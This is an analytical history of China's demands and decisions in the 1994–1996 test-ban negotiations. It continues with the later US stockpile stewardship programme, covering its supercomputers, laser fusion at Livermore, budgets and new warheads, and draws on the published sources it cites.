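The Chinese case in the 1993 texts rests mainly on the unequal numbers of tests and weapons, and simulation plays a smaller part. Tan Han, a diplomat who said he had little technical knowledge, asked about simulation and spoke of it as something Russia also had. Shen treated it as work that China needed to do. Neither argued that American computers would widen the gap under a ban.

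Chen also said that under a strict ban confidence in everyone's warheads would decline over time, and welcomed this as a way towards abolishing them. That decline would slowly reduce American superiority too. A ban would therefore preserve the American lead only if the Americans could prevent the decline by other means. Kidder and Garwin supplied that premise when they assured the Chinese that American warheads would stay reliable for generations. They meant this as proof that stopping tests was safe, but a listener who doubted that China could keep its own warheads reliable without testing had grounds for alarm.

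Norris attributed part of the fall in tests per new design, from 20 to five or six, to better computers. This suggests that a country with weaker computers would need more explosions to reach the same point. If so, an equal halt to testing would set China back more per design than a count of tests shows. None of the Chinese speakers in Paine's note raised this. Faster computers alone would not have closed the gap, though, because weapon codes also depend on past tests.

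The technical worry Chinese speakers did voice was about very small explosions. Kidder proposed allowing tests with a nuclear yield equal to about 10 kilograms of chemical explosive, to check that a warhead would not go off by accident. Hu replied that this took skill, and that a team aiming to stay below 10 kilograms sometimes got several dozen tons. Chen wanted a ban close to zero yield, because even tests below one kiloton could have great military value. The Acronym Institute later attributed China's strict position in Geneva to a similar fear, that it lacked the technology for tests the Americans and British could do.

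It is still unsettled whether any Chinese author between 1994 and 1999 made American simulation central to the case. The best-known later statement, Sha (2014), *US can untie the nuclear knot*, again relies on test counts. It compares 1,032 American tests with 45 Chinese ones and concludes that Washington's real aim was overwhelming superiority in both quantity and quality. Zhu Mingquan wrote after the US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999. In his account, American governments had been interested in a ban since the late 1950s because it would limit Soviet improvements and prevent a fourth country from getting the bomb. At that time, China was the country most eager to become a new nuclear power, apart from France.

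## 1994 to 1996: what China asked for in Geneva, and why it signed

When China entered the Geneva talks in January 1994, it had promised to help finish a treaty "no later than 1996" and still had new warheads to test. Its delegates often complained of being rushed. Johnson (2009) recounts in *Unfinished Business*, a history of the negotiation, that they repeated the date to make clear that the treaty should not be finished before 1996 either. Johnson reported on the talks from Geneva for a group of British organisations and later interviewed several of the ambassadors, including Sha Zukang.

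France also wanted to delay decisions until after its presidential election in May 1995. In mid-1994 the committee's chairman, Miguel Marín Bosch of Mexico, prepared a complete draft to speed up the negotiations. France and Britain attacked the idea, China opposed it with more restraint, and he dropped it. After that, most governments worked towards September 1996, the cut-off in American law.

Chinese delegates made six main demands. All of them took time to negotiate, which suited the weapon designers, but only some concerned the American lead.

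### No first use

The Chinese speakers at the 1993 Beijing meeting had put a no-first-use pledge ahead of a test ban, and China's delegation brought the demand to Geneva. It wanted the treaty's preamble to urge the nuclear powers to promise never to use nuclear weapons first, and never to use them against states without them. The other four nuclear powers opposed this, according to the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1995).

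A pledge by the United States not to strike first would have made its better warheads less dangerous to China without reducing the American lead. But inspectors cannot verify such a promise, so Chinese planners could hardly have relied on it.

In October 1994 a senior Foreign Ministry official told Western reporters that the American refusal was the biggest obstacle to the treaty. *China Plans 'a Few More' Nuclear Tests*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that he also said in the briefing that China had already made a political decision not to test after signing. That suggests the demand was negotiable. In September 1995 the delegation gave up related wording on "thorough nuclear disarmament", and the treaty China signed contains no such pledge.

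### How small an explosion to ban

The freeze argument shaped China's position most directly on very small explosions. The other four nuclear powers wanted the treaty to allow "hydronuclear" experiments, in which a device releases only a tiny amount of nuclear energy. The five could not agree on a limit in private talks. According to Johnson, the United States wanted to allow a yield equal to 1.8 kilograms of chemical explosive, Britain about 45 kilograms, Russia 10 tons and France 100 to 300 tons. The Chinese avoided naming a figure, but other delegations understood that they would want a higher one, perhaps 500 tons.

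The Acronym Institute attributed the differences to skill, since the others lacked American equipment and techniques. A limit of 1.8 kilograms would therefore have let American scientists keep experimenting but given the Chinese little they could use. A limit of several hundred tons would have been valuable to China. Cochran and Paine, two of the American visitors to Beijing in 1993, argued that at 100 to 200 tons designers can study fusion reactions and partly check a new boosted primary, the part of the warhead that China was trying to shrink.

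China's official position was stricter than any other country's. It asked for a ban on any weapon test explosion "which releases nuclear energy", with no minimum, and for wording without loopholes. It also refused to use wording from the 1963 treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which it had never signed. The Acronym Institute thought China mainly wanted to block a yield limit of a few kilograms, which Beijing believed would help only the United States. If so, China asked for zero because it expected the alternative to be 1.8 kilograms, and it might have been content with a limit of 500 tons.

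In June 1995 the Pentagon was pressing for a treaty that would allow tests of up to 500 tons. France had just announced that it would resume testing, and many non-nuclear states were already angry with the nuclear powers. Consumers in several countries boycotted French wine. Campaigners sent the White House large numbers of letters, and JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, found that tests below one kiloton would add little to the safety of the stockpile. On 10 August France accepted a ban on tests of any size. President Clinton did the same the next day, Britain followed in September and Russia in October.

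China had got what it asked for on the size of explosions, though Johnson gives most of the credit to protesters and American campaigners. Clinton gave up very small tests, in which the United States had an advantage, but attached conditions to his decision. These included long-term funding for stockpile stewardship and the weapons laboratories, with more money for the laboratory work that would replace the tests.

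### Peaceful explosions

China asked for strict wording on weapon tests but wanted the treaty to allow nuclear explosions for civilian purposes. The United States and the Soviet Union had tried these for mining and construction and found that the cost, contamination and safety problems outweighed the benefits. Chinese delegates cited the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which promises non-nuclear states a share in any benefits of such explosions. Scientists from Russia's atomic ministry gave China technical arguments, although Russian diplomats said they would not block an agreement.

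An exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions would have let China go on testing under another name. Designers can take similar measurements from a device that digs a harbour and from a weapon test, and an inspector could not reliably tell what they had learned. The United States could have done the same with better instruments, so the exemption was a poor long-term answer to an American lead. It makes more sense as a way to keep an option open for a few years. In *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, which draws on interviews with Chinese officials, Gill and Medeiros (2000) think it likely that the demand offered the military a chance of further tests and also slowed the talks.

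China was nearly alone in wanting the treaty to allow peaceful nuclear explosions. At the Non-Proliferation Treaty's conference in May 1995, Australia and some 40 other states pointed out in a paper that nobody had asked the International Atomic Energy Agency for a peaceful explosion and that no member state had an active programme. China had a few sentences removed but could not easily dispute the rest. Even so, early in 1996 Wu Xueqian, a former foreign minister, called the American demand for a ban on all nuclear explosions "unreasonable".

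On 6 June 1996 China dropped its demand that the treaty allow peaceful nuclear explosions. In return it asked for changes to the inspection rules and a review of the treaty after ten years, the Los Angeles Times reported in *China Detonates Nuclear Blast but Vows to Join Ban*. Under the final text, any party can ask a review conference to consider allowing peaceful explosions, but the conference can allow them only by consensus, so the other states conceded very little. On 8 June China carried out its 44th test and said it needed just one more, which fits the view that it had made the demand to buy time.

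### Intelligence and inspections

To detect tests, the treaty relies mainly on an international network of stations that monitor for explosions and sample the air for radioactive traces. A state that suspects a violation can also request an on-site inspection. China, India and Pakistan objected to allowing evidence from a state's own satellites, sensors and other intelligence, known as "national technical means".

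The Chinese objection came from another inequality. American satellites could see far more of China than China could see of the United States, and Chinese officials feared that Washington would pick out suspicious images to justify a politically motivated inspection. They proposed adding satellites to the international network, whose data every member would share. China lost on both points, as the network has no satellites and a state may use its own intelligence to request an inspection if it gathered the information in line with international law.

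China did better on the rules for inspections. The United States wanted a "red light" procedure, in which an inspection would go ahead unless the treaty organisation's Executive Council voted to stop it. China wanted a "green light" procedure, in which an inspection would need the council's approval. Near the end of the talks, the two governments negotiated directly with each other and, working from a Chinese compromise, settled on a green light that needs 30 of the council's 51 votes, according to Medeiros (2001), in *Rebuilding Bilateral Consensus*. American officials praised the Chinese for working seriously to break the deadlock, but verification specialists told the Los Angeles Times that the changes China wanted would make suspicious activity harder to monitor.

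China held firm to the end on two issues, one of which was the possible abuse of inspections, according to *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, an account from inside the delegation. Zou Yunhua, who wrote it, was an army colonel at the commission that ran China's defence industry, and served as a negotiator and expert on verification (author note in Zou (1999), *Chinese Perspectives on the South Asian Nuclear Tests*).

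China's fear of spying was separate from its fear that the ban would freeze an American lead, though both came from being the weaker side. A country with a few hundred warheads depends more than a superpower does on keeping others unsure where its warheads are and how well they work. Gill and Medeiros note that the Chinese army has long treated concealment as part of deterrence. Better warheads would have eased China's fear of spying only a little, and more test data would not have eased it at all.

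### Entry into force

China also held firm on requiring every state able to test to join before the treaty took effect. Zou listed these states as the five nuclear powers plus India, Israel and Pakistan. Britain and Russia insisted on including India too, and the negotiators ended up requiring 44 named states to ratify.

The demand that the treaty not take effect without India protected China from having to stop testing while its neighbour stayed free to test. It had little to do with American superiority. In June 1996 India announced that it would not sign, so the condition seemed likely to keep the treaty out of force for years. China, Britain and Russia still insisted on it. Their reasons may have been sincere, but the likely delay also made it easier for a government with doubts about the ban to sign.

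### Perry's offer and the question of laboratories

All six demands left computer simulation alone. The Chinese government did discuss it with the Americans, as something that China might obtain.

William Perry, the US defense secretary, visited Beijing in October 1994, less than two weeks after a Chinese test. He told a news conference that he and senior Chinese officials had discussed "ways of eliminating the need for testing" by means of computer simulation. They had talked about exchanging information, which Perry thought would be a positive step so far as it did not compromise security. A Foreign Ministry official with long experience of arms control negotiations told reporters that week that China was interested, and that all five nuclear powers found the idea attractive. But he expected non-nuclear countries to object, since they saw simulation as another form of proliferation. He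 said the idea might be technically but not politically feasible.

No exchange like the one Perry described seems to have followed. China tested four more times. American and Chinese weapons laboratories began a programme of contacts in the mid-1990s, but Medeiros says it dealt with non-proliferation, including scientists' role in export controls. The Clinton administration ended the programme after a House committee accused China in 1999 of stealing warhead designs. By then Washington was more concerned with keeping powerful computers away from Chinese weapon designers.

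Perry's offer was probably worth less than it sounds. A weapon code depends on records of past tests, and China had 41 tests to draw on. American test records would have been the valuable part, but Perry's condition about security almost certainly excluded them. He may have hoped mainly to persuade China not to test again, a stated aim of his visit. Still, the Chinese official did not reply that simulation was useless to a country with so few tests.

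He was right that non-nuclear states would object. Indonesia was already arguing that the treaty should cover "testing through super-computer simulation", and in 1995 it formally proposed a ban on all nuclear weapon testing, explosive or not. On 27 June 1995 India proposed a text that would have banned any release of nuclear energy caused by squeezing fissile or fusion material "by chemical explosive or other means". Lasers are one such means, and Johnson reads the text as a ban on inertial confinement fusion, although the Acronym Institute thought at the time that the point was unclear. India's wording would not have covered computer simulation, which releases no nuclear energy.

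Indonesia's proposal won little support. Most governments thought a treaty against explosions should not cover laboratory work, and some feared checking compliance in laboratories would be intrusive and very expensive.

By 1996 the Indian government was objecting to the whole treaty, arguing that a ban on explosions alone would leave the nuclear powers free to go on improving their weapons in laboratories, and that those powers had accepted no timetable for giving the weapons up. The United Nations General Assembly approved the text on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, with India, Bhutan and Libya voting against.

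India complained that the treaty would freeze the nuclear powers' lead while letting them keep improving their weapons in laboratories, and it aimed this complaint at all five of them, including China. Marín Bosch had said something similar early in 1995, when he was no longer chairman and didn't have to be neutral. He complained that technologically advanced nations ban a weapon or an activity for everyone else once they can do without it themselves. Deng Jiaxian and Yu Min had warned China's leaders of much the same thing in 1986.

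China did not take India's side. Johnson writes that all the nuclear powers opposed Indonesia's plan, and China's own text on scope covered only explosions. China wanted laboratory work to stay legal, though it had less to gain from this than the United States. Its leaders had backed laser fusion research since 1988, its weapon scientists would need simulation once testing stopped, and a ban on such work could have brought foreign inspectors into their laboratories.

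A government convinced that computers would preserve the American lead might have backed Indonesia even so. China's silence suggests that in 1995 its leaders saw simulation as a way to catch up at least as much as they saw it as a threat. The evidence is not strong, though, because Indonesia's idea had so little chance of success that China lost nothing by staying silent.

### China's last seven tests

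China went on testing throughout the talks. The table gives estimates of size, in kilotons, where the sources above supply them.

| Test | Date | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 39th | 5 October 1993 | The day China promised to help conclude a treaty by 1996 |
| 40th | 10 June 1994 | First year of the Geneva talks |
| 41st | 7 October 1994 | Shortly before Perry's visit; 40 to 150 kilotons |
| 42nd | 15 May 1995 | Four days after states extended the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely; 85 to 110 kilotons |
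| 43rd | 17 August 1995 | Six days after Clinton accepted zero yield |
| 44th | 8 June 1996 | Two days after China gave up peaceful explosions; 20 to 80 kilotons |
| 45th | 29 July 1996 | The day China announced its moratorium |

Gill and Medeiros calculate that the six tests between June 1994 and July 1996 came at more than twice China's average rate. They add that China had usually tested in late spring or early autumn, so the August 1995 and July 1996 tests may be a sign of haste. The army did give way slightly on timing. It had planned the May 1995 test for early in the month, during the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, and diplomats from the other nuclear powers claimed credit for getting it postponed until the conference ended.

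Specialists interviewed by the Los Angeles Times in 1994 and 1996 linked the tests to lighter warheads and submarine weapons, which agrees with Ray's history. The Foreign Ministry said the last test was to ensure the safety of China's weapons. That may also be true, since Chen Xueyin had said in 1993 that the designers needed a few more tests for safer explosives. A seismograph can measure the size of an explosion but not its purpose, so outsiders cannot be sure what each test was for.

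China's State Council gave a different chronology in 1999, when it answered the House committee's charge of theft. It said China had mastered the design of the neutron bomb and of miniaturised warheads by itself in the 1970s and 1980s. Its officials had an obvious reason to put the dates early. The claim also does not establish how much work remained between mastering a principle and having a usable warhead, the gap Yu Min had complained of in 1986.

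### Why China signed

On 26 July 1996 Clinton announced that the United States would support, unchanged, the text that the negotiating committee's chairman had proposed in June. An American speaker reported this to the Conference on Disarmament a few days later. The conference had reconvened on 29 July, the day of China's last nuclear test. China signed the treaty on 24 September, immediately after the United States.

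Gill and Medeiros describe a dispute over the treaty inside the Chinese government, with the army and the weapons complex on one side and the Foreign Ministry on the other. The weapon scientists did not oppose a treaty in principle but said that China was "not technically ready", pointing to the much larger test programmes of the other powers. They also worried that heavy spending on stockpile stewardship would let the United States stay confident in its warheads without testing, and that American missile defences might one day stop the few warheads China could fire back.

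This is better evidence than anything from 1993 that American laboratory work was part of China's case, but it is second-hand. Gill and Medeiros wrote four years after China signed, and they cite a 1997 paper by Sun Xiangli, a physicist at the IAPCM, for the objection that China was not ready. By then the stewardship programme was much larger and better known than when China's leaders made their decision.

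The Foreign Ministry argued that China's standing as a responsible great power was at stake. It added that a treaty would push the United States and Russia towards disarmament and help to keep the peace that China's economy needed. Sha Zukang made this case to the military leadership himself. The country's leaders sided with the ministry and rejected the army's recommendation to continue testing.

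China's progress on its warheads explains the timing of its concessions well, but its decision to accept a ban less well. Most of the concessions came in the summer of 1996, when one test or none remained. Gill and Medeiros think that the leaders had probably agreed in principle to a ban by 1993 or earlier, with seven tests still to come. The weapon scientists still wanted more tests in 1996, but the designs were good enough for the politicians, who required less of them. Zou writes that China already had an effective force for self-defence, and relates the decision to its policy of no first use. A country that plans only to retaliate gains less from each improvement in its warheads than one that plans to strike first at an enemy's missiles.

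Gill and Medeiros also say that stolen American data may have made Chinese designers more confident in their new warheads, but they note that people still disputed what China had taken and how much.

If Clinton had insisted on a yield limit of 1.8 kilograms, the treaty would have allowed a kind of test that only the Americans, and perhaps the British working with them, could use well. Chinese scientists would then have had a concrete grievance, and the Foreign Ministry would have found it much harder to win the argument for signing. The American and French decisions of August 1995 to support a zero-yield ban removed that obstacle but did not persuade China to sign by themselves. China held out for another ten months for the right to conduct peaceful nuclear explosions, and it tested three more times.

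In a January 1996 article in The China Journal, the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston examined whether changes in Chinese arms control policy came from learning, in which officials come to believe something new about security, or adaptation, in which they pursue the same aims by different means. More people were certainly in a position to learn. Stanford University had been training Chinese scholars in arms control since the early 1980s, other American institutions followed, and in 1988 the IAPCM helped hold China's first international conference on the subject. In 1994 Zou, who worked for the military, was already calling a test ban "an inevitable development".

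But people can call something inevitable without thinking it good. Gill and Medeiros find that China's public reasons for signing were about its national interests, with no sign that its leaders had come to see security as something that states build together. The expertise helped in the negotiations instead. Johnson links China's fuller part in the talks to Sha's arrival with a stronger team of technical and legal advisers. A delegation that can negotiate an acceptable inspection rule gives its government less to fear from the treaty.

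China came under diplomatic pressure to stop testing. Japan suspended its grants to China after the May 1995 test and, after the August test, froze them for the rest of the year. Demonstrators protested at Chinese embassies in Central Asia, where people feared fallout from the test site. Jiang Zemin, China's president, acknowledged their concerns but denied that there was any evidence of harm. After France's last test in January 1996, China was the only country still testing. When it announced its own moratorium, the government said it was responding partly to appeals from non-nuclear states.

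This pressure did not stop the tests. Some analysts think China cancelled one planned for the autumn of 1995, but it held two more the following summer. Japan never cut its low-interest loans, which made up most of its official funding for China, and by late 1996 the two governments were discussing a new package worth about $5.3 billion. China's leaders could put up with criticism for a year or two while the designers finished their work.

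Staying outside the treaty would have hurt China more than signing it, and the harm would have been lasting. China presented itself as the nuclear power that spoke for the developing world, and most of the developing world wanted the ban. Continued Chinese testing would also have freed the United States to resume testing under its 1992 law, as Paine had warned in Beijing.

By 1996 the likelier alternative to a ban was that everyone would test, rather than that China would test and catch up, as the freeze argument assumed. In the 1980s the United States had held at least 11 tests every year, and China had never held more than two in a year. Anyone in Beijing who took the American lead seriously had reason to fear a return to testing by everyone more than the treaty.

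## From 1993: how the United States replaced test explosions with computers and laboratories

In the mid-1990s, Chinese weapon scientists complained that stockpile stewardship would let the United States do without nuclear tests. The programme was still mostly a plan, and the three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, did not yet have most of the machines it would need. The last American test had taken place in September 1992. President Clinton extended the halt in July 1993 and asked for other ways to keep the warheads sound, and that November Congress told the Department of Energy to set up a stewardship programme.

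According to Sandia Lab News' *Sandia's heritage in Advanced Simulation and Computing* (2024), Victor Reis, who ran the department's weapons work, told a 1994 workshop that the laboratories had ten years to develop good enough simulations. After that the country would have to go back to testing, which would "probably not be an option". In 1995 the department founded the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI) to pay for the computers and the codes.

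Reis's warning is hard to reconcile with Richard Garwin's statement to the Chinese in Beijing a year earlier that inspection and remanufacture could keep American warheads reliable for decades or even centuries. If Garwin was right, the United States did not need the world's fastest computers to maintain its warheads, and a suspicious foreigner could ask what else they were for. But Reis's warning implied that a country without such computers might lose confidence in its warheads within about ten years, so a ban would hurt China more than the American visitors had admitted. Reis also had practical reasons to sound urgent, since he needed money from Congress and the laboratories were more likely to accept a ban if it came with interesting work.

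In August 1995, Clinton also attached conditions to a zero-yield ban, one of which was that he would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty and test if his secretaries of defense and energy could no longer vouch for a type of warhead critical to the American deterrent.

### The yearly cycle

Each year technicians take a few warheads of each type out of service and dismantle them. A warhead holds plutonium, other metals, explosives and plastics close together for decades, so the technicians look for corrosion, cracks and chemical changes. The armed services also fly copies of the weapons without the nuclear material, to check that the other parts work in flight.

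Inspectors cannot tell by looking whether a change they find matters. The laboratories therefore measure how the materials behave under conditions closer to those in an explosion, and use the measurements to replace estimates in the weapon codes. Since July 1997 they have carried out subcritical experiments on small amounts of plutonium in Nevada. At Livermore, scientists use the lasers of the National Ignition Facility (NIF) to squeeze and heat other samples. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), they recently developed a way to measure the temperature of plutonium under extreme pressure there, which earlier experiments could not do.

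The scientists then use the code to calculate how the warhead would perform with the aged or replaced part. They also run the same code on old test explosions to see whether it reproduces the records.

To judge a warhead from the results, the laboratories compare a margin with an uncertainty. The margin is the difference between a part's predicted performance and the minimum it needs to work. The uncertainty is how far off the prediction might be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warhead's first stage must release 5 units of energy to set off the second, and that the code predicts 8, give or take 1. The margin is 3 and the uncertainty is 1, a comfortable ratio of three to one. If ageing lowers the prediction to 7 and raises the uncertainty to 2, the margin is also 2 and action is needed.

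New parts can restore the margin, and so can fresh tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that technicians have to replace regularly because it decays. Computers and laboratory experiments help mainly by reducing the uncertainty. When Ray Kidder told the Chinese that American warheads were robust, he was in effect saying that their margins were wide, and a fairly crude computer code can be good enough for a warhead with a wide margin.

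This arithmetic works only if the scientists have estimated the uncertainty properly, which is much harder for a design unlike any they have tested. The calculation may leave out an effect that nobody has thought of, and running it on a faster computer will not fix that.

At the end of the cycle, the directors of the three laboratories report to the secretaries of energy and defense on whether each type of warhead is safe and reliable, and whether the country needs a nuclear test to settle any doubt. The commander of American strategic forces gives a separate opinion. Clinton ordered these reports in 1995, and Congress later made them a legal requirement. As far as the public record shows, no director has yet asked for a test in one of these reports.

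### From one trillion operations a second to 1.8 million trillion

ASCI's first big machine, ASCI Red, passed one trillion operations a second in December 1996, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia's ASCI Red, world's first teraflop supercomputer, is decommissioned*. China had signed the treaty less than three months before. During most of the Geneva talks, the American computing lead came from machines far slower than the ones that later became famous.

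The table gives speeds in trillions of operations a second. The figures for ASCI Red and El Capitan both come from Linpack, a benchmark that times a computer as it solves a very large set of equations. The figures for 1994 and 2006 are Sandia's own round numbers.

| Date | Machine | Speed | Multiple of ASCI Red in 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Record set by Sandia and Intel | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| June 1997 | ASCI Red, Sandia | 1.068 | 1 |
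| 2006 | Red Storm, Sandia | about 40 | about 37 |
| November 2024 | El Capitan, Livermore | 1,742,000 | 1.63 million |
| June 2026 | El Capitan, Livermore | 1,809,000 | 1.69 million |

From ASCI Red to El Capitan's first measurement, the speed doubled about every 16 months for 27 years. The 1997 speed is from *No. 1 system from June 1997 to June 2000*, an entry in TOP500, the standard ranking of supercomputers. The first figure for El Capitan is from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2024), which runs the weapons laboratories for the Department of Energy.

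The detail in a simulation grows much more slowly than computing power. Halving the width of the cells in a three-dimensional simulation requires eight times as many cells and usually twice as many time steps, so the computer has 16 times as much work to do. If scientists used a 1.7-million-fold increase in computing power entirely for finer cells, the cells would be about 36 times narrower. In practice, they use some of it for better physics and for running the same problem many times with slightly different assumptions.

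Linpack also suits these machines unusually well. On a second benchmark, which depends more on moving data, as many physics codes do, El Capitan reaches about 17,400 trillion operations a second, roughly one per cent of its Linpack speed (TOP500, 2026). The June 2026 TOP500 ranking also put a Chinese machine, LineShine in Shenzhen, ahead of El Capitan, and the two kept their places in November, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*.

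Reis's ten years ended in 2004. The United States did not return to testing, and the directors kept vouching for the warheads. This outcome cannot settle his disagreement with Garwin, because it would have been the same whether the computers arrived in time or the warheads needed them less than Reis feared.

### Fusion at Livermore

NIF points 192 laser beams at a target that holds a tiny capsule of fusion fuel. Construction finished in 2009, and Livermore's codes predicted that NIF would soon reach ignition, when fusion reactions heat the fuel enough to sustain themselves. A campaign to reach ignition ended in September 2012 without success. Although the scientists had some of the best computers in the world and codes built on decades of weapons work, the codes overestimated how well a new kind of target would perform.

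They succeeded ten years later. According to Science & Technology Review's *The Future of Ignition* (2025), a shot on 5 December 2022 produced more fusion energy than the lasers had delivered to the target. The lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules and the fuel released 3.15. The yield reached 5.2 megajoules in February 2024 and 8.6 on 7 April 2025, when the lasers delivered 2.08. The facility still uses far more energy than it produces.

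The 2025 record still stood in late November 2026, according to a Russian news article, *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026) ("Scientists Raise the Yield of the Fusion Reaction at NIF 2.2 Times"). Simulations had suggested that sharp edges on a layer of tungsten in the capsule's shell made the shell mix with the fuel and weaken the reaction. The scientists made capsules in which the tungsten faded in and out gradually, and in two shots these gave up to 2.2 times as many neutrons as the closest comparable shot with the old design. The scientists needed those laser shots to confirm the simulation, and a test ban rules out the equivalent test of a warhead.

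The record shot released 8.6 megajoules, about as much energy as two kilograms of TNT. That is slightly more than the 1.8-kilogram limit that Washington once wanted for hydronuclear experiments and gave up in 1995, though the comparison is loose because those experiments would have involved something much more like a real warhead. A one-kiloton test would release nearly half a million times as much energy as the record shot. Still, American weapon scientists now have a permitted source of fusion that nobody had when China signed the treaty.

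They use it for work that once took underground explosions. On 1 October 2025 they exposed plutonium samples weighing a few grams to the neutrons from a 3.6-megajoule shot, to learn how a warhead would survive a nearby nuclear explosion. Some of the plutonium came from the core of an existing W87-0 warhead, and some from a newly made core for the W87-1, which is still in development.

Parts of the facility's optics have worn, so Livermore has lowered the maximum laser energy until it finishes repairs, from 2.2 to 1.9 megajoules, less than the record shot used. It also plans to upgrade the laser to 2.6 megajoules, which it expects will make yields above 30 megajoules possible.

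### What stewardship costs

In the late 1990s the Clinton administration planned to spend about $4.5 billion a year on stewardship. For the fiscal year that began in October 2026, the Trump administration asked Congress for $27.4 billion for the weapons account, which now pays for much more than upkeep. Brandon Williams, the head of NNSA, broke the sum down for a House subcommittee in April (*Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams*, 2026).

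Research, technology and engineering would get $4.6 billion, about a sixth of the total, including $910 million for simulation and computing and $914 million for inertial confinement fusion. Another $1.5 billion of it would go to the programme that runs subcritical and similar experiments and is building two new test beds in Nevada. NNSA wants slightly more, $4.9 billion, to produce new plutonium cores for warheads.

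Congress provided $19.3 billion for the account in fiscal 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise*, and the latest request is 42 per cent higher. *Morning Briefing* (2026), from Exchange Monitor, a trade publication that follows the weapons complex, found no line for nuclear tests in the request.

Williams also told the subcommittee that NNSA would "no longer be defined solely as a scientific stewardship organization" and would concentrate on producing weapons. This suggests that the balance of the work has changed since the 1990s, and a Chinese reader could reasonably conclude the same. It doesn't show that the laboratories were secretly concentrating on weapons production in 1996.

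### Did it preserve the arsenal or improve it?

Christopher Paine, who had compiled the note of the 1993 meeting in Beijing, was a leading critic of the programme by 1997. He and Matthew McKinzie argued in a report for the Natural Resources Defense Council that the Department of Energy meant to keep designing nuclear weapons under the ban, and cited the department's own planning documents as evidence.

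The laboratories sometimes used similar language in public. Sandia National Laboratories' announcement of ASCI Red's first trillion operations a second, *Sandia Putting Expertise in Advanced Software Applications into Teraflops Supercomputer*, gave the aim as moving weapons "design and maintenance" from testing to simulation. A later release, *DOE ASCI Teraflops Computer Fully Running for First Time*, gave it as evaluating an ageing stockpile. Press officers choose their words loosely, so the difference may mean little. But designing and maintaining warheads take largely the same skills and codes, and a laboratory that can calculate how an old warhead has changed can also calculate the effect of a deliberate change.

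The United States gained new military options after 1992. In 1997 it brought into service the B61-11, a bomb that burrows into the ground before exploding, made by putting the nuclear parts of an older bomb into a hard steel case. From 2008 to 2018 it refitted the W76, its most numerous submarine warhead, under a life-extension programme, which replaces ageing parts so that a warhead can serve for decades more. The refitted warhead also got a new fuze that sets the best height for the explosion. In 2017 Hans Kristensen, McKinzie and Theodore Postol estimated that the fuze had roughly tripled the killing power of the American missile force against hardened targets such as missile silos.

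The most recent example is the B61-13 bomb, which NNSA began producing in May 2025. Williams said the bomb gives the president more options against "certain harder and large-area military targets". In its budget request for fiscal 2026, the Department of Energy (2025) listed "military effectiveness" with safety, security and reliability among the goals of the weapons account.

Defenders of the programme point out that the B61-11, the refitted W76 and the B61-13 all use nuclear designs that the United States had tested before 1992. Mark Schneider, the former Pentagon official who wants a return to testing, even complains that American warheads have not improved in performance since then. He and McKinzie disagree less than they seem to, because Schneider is judging the nuclear device and McKinzie is judging how well the whole weapon destroys its target.

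Outside scientific reviews support the claim that the United States can preserve its warheads without testing. The National Academies panel of 2002 expected that the country could keep confidence in its existing warheads. In 2009 the JASON scientists found no evidence that ageing and refits had made the warheads harder to certify, and they thought similar refits could extend the warheads' lives for decades. Laboratory directors have usually been more guarded. Paul Robinson, who then ran Sandia, told senators in 1999 that giving up testing meant living with uncertainty.

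Neither review says that the laboratories could design something new with confidence, which is the part of the American lead that Chinese critics had most reason to worry about. On the evidence so far, the critics were right that the United States would go on improving its weapons under a ban. But most of the gain came from fuzes, guidance and casings, which a test ban doesn't restrict. The American missile force would probably have got its better fuze even without El Capitan. The codes and old test records played a smaller part, giving designers confidence that a tested nuclear device would still work with changed parts and in a different case.

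This distinction may not reassure China. A country that relies on a few hundred warheads to survive a first strike and hit back has more to fear from warheads that can reliably destroy silos than from a more advanced nuclear design. China therefore has good reason to worry about American weapons, but that is a weak argument against the test ban.

#### The W87-1 and the W93

Two warheads in development make it harder to distinguish preserving the stockpile from improving it. The W87-1 will replace an older warhead on land-based missiles, and the W93 will go on submarines. Williams expects production of the first W87-1 in the early 2030s and of the W93 in the mid-2030s. When El Capitan first topped the rankings, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2024) said that scientists would use it both to maintain the ageing stockpile and to work on these two warheads.

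NNSA calls the W87-1 a modification of the existing W87. It has said that the W93's main nuclear parts will follow designs that are in service or that the United States has tested. By this account, both warheads stay close to tested designs. Critics reply that a new warhead for a new missile counts as an improvement wherever its parts come from.

The dispute extends to the warheads' plutonium cores. If plutonium ages quickly, the United States needs new cores just to maintain its existing warheads. If it ages slowly, new cores are mainly for new warheads. In 2026 NNSA tried to withhold the unclassified summary of a JASON study of plutonium ageing, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026). The Union, which opposes the new production, says the summary casts doubt on the need to replace ageing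 cores urgently. *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* (Spaulding and Asplund, 2026) makes the same case, but Spaulding works for the Union, so the two sources are not independent. Their reading is consistent with a 2006 JASON review, which estimated that the cores of most American warheads would last at least a century.

NNSA also argues that, even if the critics are right about ageing, a country that can't make cores can't replace a warhead type that develops some other fault, and that every other nuclear power can presumably make them. This is a reasonable argument for making some cores, but a weaker one for hurrying.

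### Can a laboratory certify a new design without a test?

In the 2000s the United States came close to finding out whether its laboratories could certify a new warhead without a nuclear test. In 2004 Congress began to fund the Reliable Replacement Warhead, which was meant to be easier to build and to have wider margins than the warheads it replaced, so that no test would be needed. Los Alamos and Livermore competed to design it, and in 2007 NNSA chose Livermore's entry, mainly because it was more confident that this design could be certified without a test. JASON reviewed the plans that year and said that the laboratories needed to do more experiments and analysis before they could certify it. Congress then cut off the money, and the Obama administration dropped the project in 2009.

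NNSA was free to choose the more ambitious design but took the one it could better support with old data, as defenders of stewardship would predict.

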